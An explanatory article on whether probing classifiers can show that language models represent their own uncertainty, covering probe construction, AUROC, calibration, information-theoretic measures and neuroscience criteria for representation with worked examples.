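# Can probing classifiers show that a language model represents its own uncertainty? Tests drawn from neuroscience

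## Language models, probes and the question of uncertainty

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, including the answer that follows a question. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers have looked inside such models for signs of uncertainty. They usually use a probing classifier, or probe, which is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed.

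Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, for the birth years of thousands of notable people. The model answered 1972 for the American wrestler Yokozuna, who was born in 1966. A probe applied to the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model had produced any digits, gave a score among the lowest for any question the model got wrong. The researchers had trained the probe on general trivia and had not set aside any birth-year questions for training.

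Not every case fits the interpretation that the model was unsure and the probe detected it. The model placed A. A. Milne's birth ten years late, yet the probe gave that answer one of the highest scores among the model's errors. It also gave a correct answer about the actor Jim Carter one of the lowest scores among the correct answers. The researchers picked out these extremes by hand. Over the whole set, given a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the probe scores the correct one higher 76% of the time, so it does predict errors, but imperfectly. What that shows about the model depends on what the probe reads and what its score measures.

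### How text becomes probabilities

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, which in Mistral 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, an attention step brings information to each position only from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token position and one layer is a hidden state. A question of twenty tokens therefore produces 640 hidden states, one for each token at each layer.

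Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took their reading from the hidden state at the last token of the question. They chose this position because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so that state can draw on the entire question but none of the answer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix (the unembedding matrix) and gets one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

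$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the model has written "19" and only three digits could come next, with logits of 2 for "7", 1 for "6" and 0 for "5". Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model selects a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The output probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Many researchers measure a model's uncertainty by its output probability. But this is the probability of a particular string, and a model can spread its probability over several wordings of one answer, so each wording can have a low probability even when the answer as a whole has a high one. The hidden states also contain much information that the final layer represents less directly, which is why probing them is attractive.

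### How researchers build and test a probe

Most probes in this literature are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the results and pass the total through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. In symbols, as in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the squeezing function. Training consists of finding the $w$ and $b$ that best reproduce a label, the measured stand-in for uncertainty. In the Yokozuna case the label is correctness: 1 if the model's answer matches the reference, 0 if it does not.

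Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler method. They averaged the model's hidden states separately for questions it answered correctly and questions it answered wrongly, then took the direction from the wrong-answer average to the correct-answer average. A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the averages. For example, if each hidden state had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the averages were (4, 3) for correct answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones, the direction would be (3, 4), its length 5 and the midpoint (2.5, 1). A question with the hidden state (1, 0) would then score (−1.5 × 3 − 1 × 4) / 5 = −1.7, well on the wrong-answer side of the midpoint.

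Researchers deliberately use a simple classifier because a powerful one might compute the property itself from other information in the hidden state. Its success would then be evidence more about the classifier than about the model. If a linear classifier succeeds, the information was already present in an accessible form.

A probe with thousands of weights can also fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers score it on questions it wasn't trained on. Choosing the best of 32 layers can inflate the score by chance too. *LUMOS* (2026), which tracks what models retain from their training data, therefore uses three sets of questions: one to train a probe at each layer, one to choose the layer and one to report the result. Related items must also stay in the same set. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier paper on the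 same model had inflated results because several rows came from each source item and a random split put rows from the same item on both sides.

### What the scores measure

The simplest score for a probe is accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right. Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the others. The model that Kirin studied solves about 95% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, so a classifier that ignored the hidden states and always predicted success would be about 95% accurate.

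For this reason most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The 76% in the birth-year test is an AUROC of 0.76.

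A probe's score depends heavily on where it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) probed another version of Mitral 7B Instruct on trivia questions and got 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The score also has to be compared with a baseline. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe reading the last token of a programming task predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests. Prompt length alone, which requires no access to the model, gave 0.657.

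When the label is a quantity instead of a yes or no, the usual score is R-squared, the share of the label's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. R-squared is 0 if every prediction is the average and 1 if every prediction is exact. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, trained probes to predict stated confidence, the confidence that a model reports when asked. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, R-squared was about 0.75 at the line break just after the answer and about 0.2 at the last token before the answer began.

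Calibration is a different virtue. A set of confidences is calibrated if they match the frequency of success. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

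$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, then answers another 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 26 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Confidence can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence value does not change the AUROC but can make the ECE much worse. Kumaran and colleagues report an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma's stated confidence on trivia.

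### Uncertainty in bits

AUROC and accuracy describe how well one probe performs. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to speak about how much there is to find. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty in a variable $X$ that takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0, because the outcome is certain. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

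Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the average entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result correctly nine times in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

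A probe's verdict can take the place of the friend's report. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and a probe predicts whether each answer is correct with 75% accuracy on both right and wrong answers. The probe's verdict then carries only 0.19 bits of information about the outcome, out of a possible 1 bit. If the model instead answers 95% of questions correctly, less than 0.29 bits are available. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between a network's representations and a property.

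Two kinds of uncertainty are easily confused here. The bits just counted concern the experimenter's uncertainty about whether the model's answer is right. The uncertainty that people hope to find is the model's own uncertainty about the question, such as whether Yokozuna was born in 1966, 1972 or some other year. A barometer reduces a weather forecaster's uncertainty about rain without being uncertain about anything itself.

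### From decoding to representation

Researchers often infer that a language model represents its uncertainty from the fact that uncertainty can be decoded from its hidden states. Some state this conclusion more strongly than others. Orgad and colleagues take the success of their probes to suggest that models "encode information about the truthfulness of their outputs". *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and takes strong probing results to suggest that "LLMs inherently possess self-knowledge".

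The wrestler Yokozuna is far less famous than Albert Einstein or Charles Darwin, whose birth years Mistral gave correctly with the highest scores. Models tend to fail on obscure people, so a probe that detected only obscurity would predict errors rather well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues checked for a version of this problem by training a classifier on the text of the questions alone, without Mistral's hidden states. On trivia like its training data, the text classifier beat the probe, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.80. On birth years, the probe did better, with 0.76 against 0.67. This is evidence that the hidden states contain information that the text classifier missed and that carries over to new material. That information could still be the model's internal record of how famous a person is, since such a record would carry over too.

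Even if a signal did track uncertainty, the model might not use it. Kirin compares a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up sounds that the patient need not hear. Belinkov makes the same criticism of probing in general, since a probe's good performance shows that hidden states correlate with a property but not whether the model uses that property.

Neuroscientists have long debated the same step for recordings of the brain. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, describe a typical experiment by Vilares and colleagues. People in a scanner judged the location of a hidden point from a cloud of dots scattered around it. A wider scatter made the location more uncertain, and activity in the early visual cortex rose with the scatter. But a wider scatter also changed the image, so the activity could have reflected the image rather than uncertainty.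 Walker and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the fact that uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs about the world, whereas an experimenter can directly measure a feature of the world such as the tilt of a line.

They judge such claims by four criteria. Sensitivity requires the activity to carry information about the uncertainty, and it is the criterion that a probe's held-out score addresses most directly. Specificity requires the activity to still track uncertainty when a rival feature, such as the fame of the person in the question, stays fixed. These two terms are unrelated to the quantities of the same names in medical testing. Invariance requires the activity to stay the same when other features change but the uncertainty does not. Functionality requires later computation to use the activity, so that it affects what the system does.

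## The four criteria neuroscience uses for representation

Walker and colleagues stated their four criteria in words. The same eight researchers later expressed them as formulas in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026). The formulas cover representations of anything, not only of uncertainty. Pohl and colleagues intend them to spell out what neuroscientists already do in practice, and do not recommend any particular statistical technique.

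In their running example, an experimenter shows people apples, records their brain activity and notes which apples they eat. The feature of interest, $s$, is ripeness, $r$ is the recorded activity, and $n$ is another feature, such as colour. If the ripe apples in the experiment tend to be red, activity that tracks only colour will also predict ripeness, and an experimenter who never recorded colour would mistake it for a ripeness signal. Testing a variety of apple that can be green when ripe would expose the mistake.

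In a language model, $s$ would be the model's uncertainty about a question, $r$ a hidden state or a readout computed from one, and $n$ something like the fame of the person in the question. Nobody can check a model's uncertainty directly, as an experimenter can check whether an apple is ripe by cutting it open. The formulas assume that $s$ is known, and a poor label for it weakens every later result.

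### The formulas

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about $s$ that the activity removes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

The mutual information between the activity and a feature, divided by the feature's entropy, ranges from 0, where the activity carries no information about the feature, to 1, where someone could infer the feature from the activity without error. Dividing by the entropy makes results from different data comparable. If a model answers half its questions correctly, the entropy of correctness is 1 bit, so a readout with 0.2 bits of information about correctness has 20% of the total. If the model answers 95% of them correctly, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, and the same 0.2 bits are about 70% of it.

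A representation can be inaccurate, so its sensitivity need not be near 1. Someone who knows little about trees may often mistake other species for beeches, but the activity behind those judgements could still represent tree species. Sensitivity also does not rise as the brain processes a signal. According to the data processing inequality, each step in a causal chain can preserve or lose information about a feature but cannot add any. A sophisticated enough decoder can already recover an object's category from activity in early visual areas. Activity in later areas improves on this, according to Pohl and colleagues, by following the category more closely and the angle of view less. The same theorem applies to a language model, whose hidden states cannot contain more information about a question than the question's text and the model's weights do together.

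In the 2026 paper, specificity has the same numerator as sensitivity but a different denominator:

$$\text{specificity (2026 sense)} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}$$

Specificity is the share of the activity's own variation that the feature accounts for. Suppose $s$ is a fair coin toss, one neuron copies it perfectly and a second neuron fires at random half the time. The pair has a sensitivity of 1, because the first neuron's activity shows how the coin landed. Its specificity is 0.5, because one of its two bits of variation is noise. A whole hidden state would have very low specificity to uncertainty, since it must also vary with the words, the grammar and the topic.

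Invariance concerns the rival feature:

$$\text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r\mid s)}{H(r\mid s)}$$

The bar means "given", so $I(n;r\mid s)$ is the information that the activity carries about colour among apples of equal ripeness. The denominator is all the variation in the activity among those apples. Invariance is 1 if colour accounts for none of that variation and 0 if colour accounts for all of it. The comparison has to be among equally ripe apples because, if ripe apples tend to be red, a ripeness signal will also correlate with colour, and that correlation alone doesn't violate invariance.

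Conditional sensitivity reverses the comparison and holds the rival feature fixed:

$$\text{conditional sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r\mid n)}{H(s\mid n)}$$

The test is whether the activity still differs between ripe and unripe apples of the same colour. If the activity follows only colour, it will not differ, and the value is 0. The test requires some variation in ripeness within each colour. If every red apple were ripe and every green one unripe, the denominator would be zero and no amount of data could separate a ripeness signal from a colour signal.

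Researchers seldom compute these ratios directly. Estimating the entropy of a hidden state with 4,096 continuous values would take far more data than anyone has, and sorting the values into a few bins introduces biases. Instead, they use the accuracy of a decoder, such as a probe, as a proxy for sensitivity. For specificity in the 2026 sense, they build an encoding model, which predicts the activity from the feature, and measure how much of the activity's variance it explains. If adding the rival feature to that model does not improve its predictions, they treat the activity as invariant to the rival, although a different model might show a dependence.

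### Three readouts with the same accuracy

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 500 are about rare entities and 500 are about common ones. A model is uncertain about 400 of the rare-entity questions and 100 of the common-entity questions. Three readouts each flag some questions as uncertain. Readout A flags every rare-entity question and no others. Readout B matches the model's true state 80% of the time for both kinds of question. Readout C, which lies between A and B, matches the true state 90% of the time when rarity correctly predicts that state and 40% of the time when it doesn't.

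| Type of question | Number | A flags | B flags | C flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare entity, model uncertain | 400 | 400 | 320 | 360 |
| Rare entity, model certain | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Common entity, model uncertain | 100 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Common entity, model certain | 400 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

The model is uncertain on half of the 1,000 questions, so whether it is uncertain on a given question carries 1 bit of information. Each readout is right on 800 questions. Each verdict therefore has an 80% chance of being right, which leaves 0.72 bits unresolved, so all three readouts have a sensitivity of 0.28 bits.

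Readouts A and B differ once rarity is held fixed. Among the rare questions, 80% leave the model uncertain, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Readout A flags every rare question, so its output adds no information and its conditional sensitivity is 0. Readout B flags 340 of them, and 320 of those (94%) leave the model uncertain, as do half of the 160 it does not flag. Knowing B's output therefore reduces the average entropy by a quarter, from 0.72 to 0.54 bits. The common questions give the same figure by symmetry, so B's conditional sensitivity is 0.25.

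Invariance is measured across questions on which the model is in the same state, such as the 500 on which it is uncertain. Readout A flags all the rare questions and none of the common ones, so rarity accounts for all the variation in its output and its invariance is 0. Readout B flags 80% of each group, so rarity accounts for none of the variation and its invariance is 1.

| Measure | A | B | C |
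|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Specificity, 2026 sense | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| True-negative rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Conditional sensitivity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Invariance | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |

Readout C has a fairly high invariance of 0.79, but its conditional sensitivity is only about a third of B's. A readout can have high invariance and still be useless. A coin toss, for example, has an invariance of 1 because it does not depend on rarity or on anything else.

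An experimenter could also separate the readouts by choosing different questions. Suppose half the rare questions and half the common ones leave the model uncertain. Then A's accuracy drops to 50%, C's drops to 65%, and B's stays at 80%. Neuroscientists who study how the brain represents number similarly construct sets of dots whose number, size and spacing vary as independently as possible, although these features usually vary together in nature.

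### Three meanings of specificity

The meaning of "specificity" changed between the two papers. The 2023 test holds fixed another feature that could explain the activity. Walker and colleagues illustrated it with uncertainty about the tilt of a striped pattern (a grating). Tilt is harder to judge when the grating is faint, so activity that represents this uncertainty should change with contrast. But it should also vary with uncertainty among gratings of equal contrast, because otherwise it may represent only contrast.

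The 2026 paper covers that idea mainly under conditional sensitivity and defines specificity as $I(s;r)/H(r)$. The change matters in practice because, in the example, specificity under this definition is 0.28 for all three readouts, including the one that follows only rarity, while conditional sensitivity distinguishes them.

In medical testing, specificity has a third meaning, the true-negative rate, which is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. This rate does not distinguish the three readouts either, because each correctly leaves 400 of the 500 "certain" questions unflagged, for a rate of 0.80. From here on, specificity has its 2023 meaning.

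### Why functionality needs causal evidence

Functionality has no formula of this kind. A brain area counts as functional for ripeness if later processes, such as deciding whether to eat the apple, get their information about ripeness from it. This is a causal claim, and mutual information doesn't capture causal direction because it is symmetric: the activity carries as much information about the decision as the decision does about the activity.

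Pohl and colleagues describe two ways that brain activity can predict a decision without causing it. Activity may spill over from the area that represents ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. Recordings from the neighbouring area would predict both the ripeness of the apple and whether the person eats it, yet destroying that area would not affect the decision. Another area may monitor the person's behaviour, so that its activity results from the decision instead of causing it. A hidden state that predicts when a language model will decline to answer could likewise be a by-product.

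Experimenters can narrow the possibilities without intervening, for example by keeping the stimulus constant and testing whether chance fluctuations in the activity predict what the subject does. Bradley and colleagues used a flat image of a rotating transparent cylinder, which viewers see turning sometimes one way and sometimes the other, although the image favours neither. Activity in the middle temporal area, a region of the visual cortex that responds to motion, predicted which direction the subject reported. The stimulus can't explain that correlation, but an unrecorded part of the brain could still drive both the activity and the report.

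Intervening on neural activity can show that it affects behaviour. Salzman and colleagues used microelectrodes to stimulate neurons in the middle temporal area of monkeys. When they stimulated neurons that prefer a certain direction of motion, the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. The images and the task stayed the same, so the change in reports must have come from the change in activity.

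The 2023 review also defines functionality in causal terms. But most studies of uncertainty in the brain only record activity, so Walker and colleagues let correlational evidence count towards the criterion. A claim that a neural signal of uncertainty "is functional" may therefore mean only that the signal correlates with behaviour.

### Uncertainty in the visual cortex

Two of the best-known studies concern the tilt of a grating. Both model how the visual cortex responds to tilt and derive uncertainty about the tilt from that model, instead of searching the brain for activity that correlates with a label.

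Van Bergen and colleagues (2015) scanned people who looked at gratings and reported their tilt. The analysis, as Walker and colleagues describe it, uses the typical response of each small volume of visual cortex to each tilt, and the random variation around that response, to calculate the probability of any pattern of activity for a given tilt. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each tilt for the pattern observed on a particular trial. This distribution is narrow if the pattern fits 45 degrees well and every other tilt badly, and wide if it fits every tilt from 30 to 60 degrees about equally well. The researchers took its width as the brain's uncertainty on that trial.

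The decoded uncertainty passed a test of sensitivity. It was higher for slanted gratings, which people judge less precisely than vertical or horizontal ones, and it correlated with how much people's reports varied. This correlation persisted when the researchers held the image constant, so features of the image could not account for it.

Later work repeated this result for moving patterns and tested several alternative explanations. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (2023) reports that decoded uncertainty predicted how variable people's behaviour was, after the analysis accounted for differences between people and between directions of motion. The regression coefficient was 5.93, with a 95% interval from 1.98 to 9.96. The data were 157 times more probable if the effect existed than if it did not. The average strength of the brain signal, head movements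 and eye position did not explain the effect.

Walker, Cotton and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys that sorted gratings into two categories. They trained an artificial neural network to estimate how probable each trial's neural activity was under each possible tilt. In the monkeys' task, a good decision depends on uncertainty as well as on the apparent tilt. Suppose one category is narrow, with only gratings close to vertical, and the other is wide, with gratings of all tilts. If a grating is seen clearly and has a moderate tilt, it belongs to the wide category. If the view is blurred, a grating with the same apparent tilt could easily be nearly vertical, so the narrow category becomes a better guess. The uncertainty estimated from the neurons helped account for the monkeys' choices, even among trials with the same image.

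This test is demanding because it combines specificity with functionality. If decoded uncertainty predicts behaviour while the image stays the same, neither contrast nor any other property of the image can explain the relationship. Internal factors still could, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a lapse of attention might make the neural activity less precise and independently make responses erratic. Both studies recorded activity without changing it, so their evidence of functionality is correlational.

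When a language model processes the same question twice, its hidden states at the end of the question are essentially identical, so researchers cannot correlate natural fluctuations in those states with the model's behaviour, as they can in brains. However, they can change a hidden state directly and rerun the rest of the model, with a precision that no experiment on a brain can match.

### Confidence in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats

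Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, studied rats that made decisions based on either smells or sounds. The orbitofrontal cortex is a region at the front of the brain that helps evaluate expected outcomes. Confidence here means the probability that a decision just made is correct. The researchers measured confidence by how long a rat was willing to wait for its reward, since waiting is worthwhile only if the choice was probably right.

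Walker and colleagues cite this study as one that passes all four tests. Individual neurons tracked the rats' confidence (sensitivity), even after accounting for the features of the smell or sound (specificity). The signal was present for both senses (invariance to the source of the evidence). The evidence for functionality is that the signal correlated with how the rats learned from the outcome. Masset and colleagues were looking for a signal that serves several behaviours, because they thought confidence should not be tied to one sense or one kind of action.

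The functional evidence is again weak because it is only correlational. However, an earlier experiment had already included an intervention on the same region. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. An 80:20 mixture was easy and a 56:44 mixture was hard. A correct choice earned a drop of water after a delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. The rats received no signal after a wrong choice, so they eventually had to give up and start again. The researchers withheld the water on 10 to 15% of correct trials so that they could also measure how long a rat would wait after a correct choice.

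They also worked out how long an ideal rat should wait. Each second without water makes it more likely that the choice was wrong, so the chance of a reward in the next moment falls. The rat should leave when that chance drops below the rate at which it could earn rewards by starting new trials. With confidence $C$, a typical reward delay $\tau$ and a reward rate elsewhere of $\kappa$, the best waiting time is

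$$t^{*} = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

In the experiment, $\tau$ was 1.5 seconds. If $\kappa\tau$ is 0.2, for example, a rat that is 90% confident should wait 5.4 seconds, and one that is 60% confident should wait 2.7 seconds.

All ten rats behaved much as the model predicts. Their choices were more accurate on trials where they waited longer, even for mixtures of the same difficulty. The easier the mixture, the longer they waited after correct choices and the less they waited after wrong ones. The pattern after wrong choices makes sense because an easy mixture leads to an error only when the rat's impression of it lands just on the wrong side of the boundary, where confidence is low. Difficulty alone cannot explain the waiting times, because the rats waited for different times after smelling the same mixture, depending on whether they had chosen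 correctly.

The researchers then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, and compared those sessions with sessions in which the rats received salt water or no injection. The drug did not change the rats' accuracy or their average waiting time. But their waiting time depended less on whether they were right. They gave up sooner after correct choices and waited longer after wrong ones, whereas a general loss of patience or interest in the reward would have shortened both waits.

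The effect also depended on where the drug was injected. In three rats the tubes turned out to be too far to the side, and the drug affected neither choices nor waiting. In two others the tubes reached the piriform cortex, which processes smell, and those rats became worse at telling the odours apart.

This is much stronger evidence for functionality than a correlation, but it concerns a region rather than a particular signal, because muscimol suppressed all the neurons around the injection, not only those whose firing follows confidence. Lak and colleagues also leave open whether the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence or receives it from elsewhere, though they think the second is more likely. Deleting a whole layer or component of a language model has the same limitation, because the damage may come from losing its other functions.

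### Partial passes and unmeasured rivals

The case for confidence in the orbitofrontal cortex thus draws on separate experiments. This is typical, as Pohl and colleagues note that few studies provide evidence on all four criteria and that a strong case emerges only from a combination. Whether a study meets a criterion is also a matter of degree. The 2023 review marks which criteria each study passed, but adds that the strength of the evidence varies with effect size, number of subjects, task and measurement method. In the worked example, readout C would pass a test that required only a conditional sensitivity above zero.

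A pass also depends on which rival features researchers thought to measure, and research on number shows how long it can take to settle what a region represents. Lesions and temporary inactivation of the parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, impair number processing in people and monkeys. Activity there depends on how many items are presented, and several studies found that it does not depend on low-level visual features or on whether the items are seen or heard. But in one brain-imaging study, the number that an area responded to most also depended on the size of the items, and in another, the activity depended on the printed size of the numerals. The region may represent some mixture of number and size.

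As a possible reconciliation, Pohl and colleagues suggest that the neurons may carry a mixed quantity most of the time and represent number specifically only when the task requires it. If so, a failure of invariance across tasks would not show that the neurons don't represent number. The same could be true of a language model whose hidden states separate uncertainty cleanly from difficulty only when the prompt asks for a confidence rating.

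The worked example likewise depends on what the experimenter measured. Without recording rarity, the experimenter would have no reason to prefer readout B to readout A. B's perfect score shows only that it is invariant to rarity. B might still vary with the question's length or subject, and the table would not show it.

Another weakness of invariance is that the evidence for it is a failure to detect something. A decoder can miss information that is in a form it cannot use, so it sets only a lower limit on the information that activity contains. If a probe detects uncertainty but not rarity, the hidden state may still carry at least as much information about rarity. A small sample or a crude probe makes sensitivity harder to demonstrate but invariance easier.

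## Deciding what the model is uncertain about and how to measure it

Uncertainty depends on the observer as well as on the thing observed, unlike the tilt of a grating or the number of dots on a screen. When asked what year the wrestler Yokozuna was born, a wrestling fan can be sure of the answer while someone new to the sport is unsure, and we can't tell from facts about Yokozuna alone which of them is uncertain.

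An observer receives an input $I$, such as an image or a question, and estimates a quantity $s$, such as the tilt or the birth year. Walker and colleagues define the observer's uncertainty as the spread of the posterior distribution $p(s \mid I)$, the probability the observer gives each value of $s$ after receiving the input. The posterior depends on the observer's assumptions about how the world produces such inputs, and those assumptions can be wrong. So two observers with different assumptions can have different uncertainty about $s$ given the same input.

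Researchers also have to choose a measure of spread. If an observer splits the probability equally between 1966 and 1967, the entropy is 1 bit and the standard deviation is half a year. Splitting it equally between 1866 and 1966 leaves the entropy at 1 bit but raises the standard deviation to 50 years. Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the candidates are, which is a drawback for birth years but makes it suitable for questions such as the capital of a country.

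### Estimates from input, behaviour and activity

Since nobody can observe uncertainty directly, experimenters estimate it from the input, from behaviour or from neural activity.

Uncertainty can be estimated from a feature of the input that should make any observer less certain, such as the scatter of the dots in the experiment by Vilares and colleagues. A more careful method is to calculate the posterior of an ideal observer, who knows how the experiment generates its stimuli and applies Bayes' rule without error. Both methods leave out uncertainty that arises inside the observer, from noisy neurons or faulty processing. With language models, the equivalent is to assume that hard questions leave the model uncertain. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, checked this assumption on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.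 They had a small Qwen model answer each question repeatedly and counted the different meanings among its answers. The counts overlapped across the official difficulty levels, so difficulty was at best a partial guide to this model's uncertainty.

Behavioural estimates of uncertainty include confidence ratings, the variability of someone's answers and how long a rat waits for its water. They reflect both internal and external sources of uncertainty. But people have limited insight into their own uncertainty, and other processes also affect behaviour. Impatience, for instance, can shorten a rat's wait.

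To estimate uncertainty from activity, researchers need a hypothesis about how neurons encode $s$. Van Bergen and colleagues made this kind of estimate when they decoded a distribution of tilts from the visual cortex.

### Looking for a correlate or assuming a code

Walker and colleagues describe a correlational approach, in which researchers estimate uncertainty from input or behaviour and search for brain activity that varies with the estimate. Vilares and colleagues, for example, compared the scatter of the dots with activity in every small volume of the brain. The approach requires no theory of how the brain represents the location of the dots, so it can find a signal of uncertainty in a region that does not represent the location.

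The code-driven approach starts from a model of how activity represents $s$ and derives the uncertainty from that model. For example, Geurts and colleagues showed people faint gratings and asked them to report the tilt and how uncertain they were about it. They decoded a distribution over tilts for each trial, much as van Bergen and colleagues had. People reported more uncertainty on trials where the distribution was wider. The researchers had not used those reports to build the model, so the agreement was an independent test of it.

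Two families of codes are prominent in this work. In a probabilistic population code, the joint activity of many neurons represents how likely each tilt is. In simple versions, each neuron responds most strongly to one tilt, with random variation, and the overall level of activity indicates the uncertainty. In a sampling code, the activity at any moment represents one tilt drawn at random from the posterior, so uncertainty appears as variation in the activity over time or across neurons.

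Most probing of language models is correlational. Researchers choose a label, such as whether an answer is correct, and train a probe to predict it from hidden states, without a theory of how those states represent the subject of the question, such as a person's birth year. A code-driven study could instead model how hidden states vary with the birth years of famous people and use that model to derive a distribution over birth years for an obscure person. It could then test whether the language model errs more often when the distribution is wide, without ever training on errors. One obstacle is that models of brain activity rely on how the activity varies when the same stimulus is repeated. Hidden states do not vary when the same prompt is repeated, so the study would have to estimate the spread from differences between questions.

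A code-driven test can also fail more easily than a correlational search. It requires one specified readout to correlate with behaviour, whereas the search succeeds if any of many brain regions does. A probe search over many layers and token positions can likewise succeed at any of them. The label is the only part of such a study that refers to uncertainty, so the interpretation of a successful probe depends on what the label measures.

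### Correctness and next-token entropy as labels

For multiple-choice questions, a program can check the model's answers against the correct ones. For free text, researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers, as *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) does for trivia questions, but any mistakes the judge makes end up in the labels. The questions must also be hard enough. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe will not learn to recognise uncertainty if the model has memorised the training questions or if they are all easy for it.

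Even a flawless correctness label reflects more than uncertainty. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 60% on each of two questions and gets only one right. The labels differ, although the model is equally uncertain about both. Such chance differences average out over many questions, but the model's accuracy may still differ from its confidence. If a model gives its top answers a probability of 90% and only 60% of them are right, a good correctness probe will output about 60%. That estimate of the model's reliability is more useful to a user than the model's overconfident probability, but it doesn't measure the model's own uncertainty.

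The entropy of the next token can be computed without a reference answer. In the earlier example of three possible digits after "19", it is 1.20 bits. This figure depends partly on a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax function. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy to 0.64 bits without changing the hidden states at that position.

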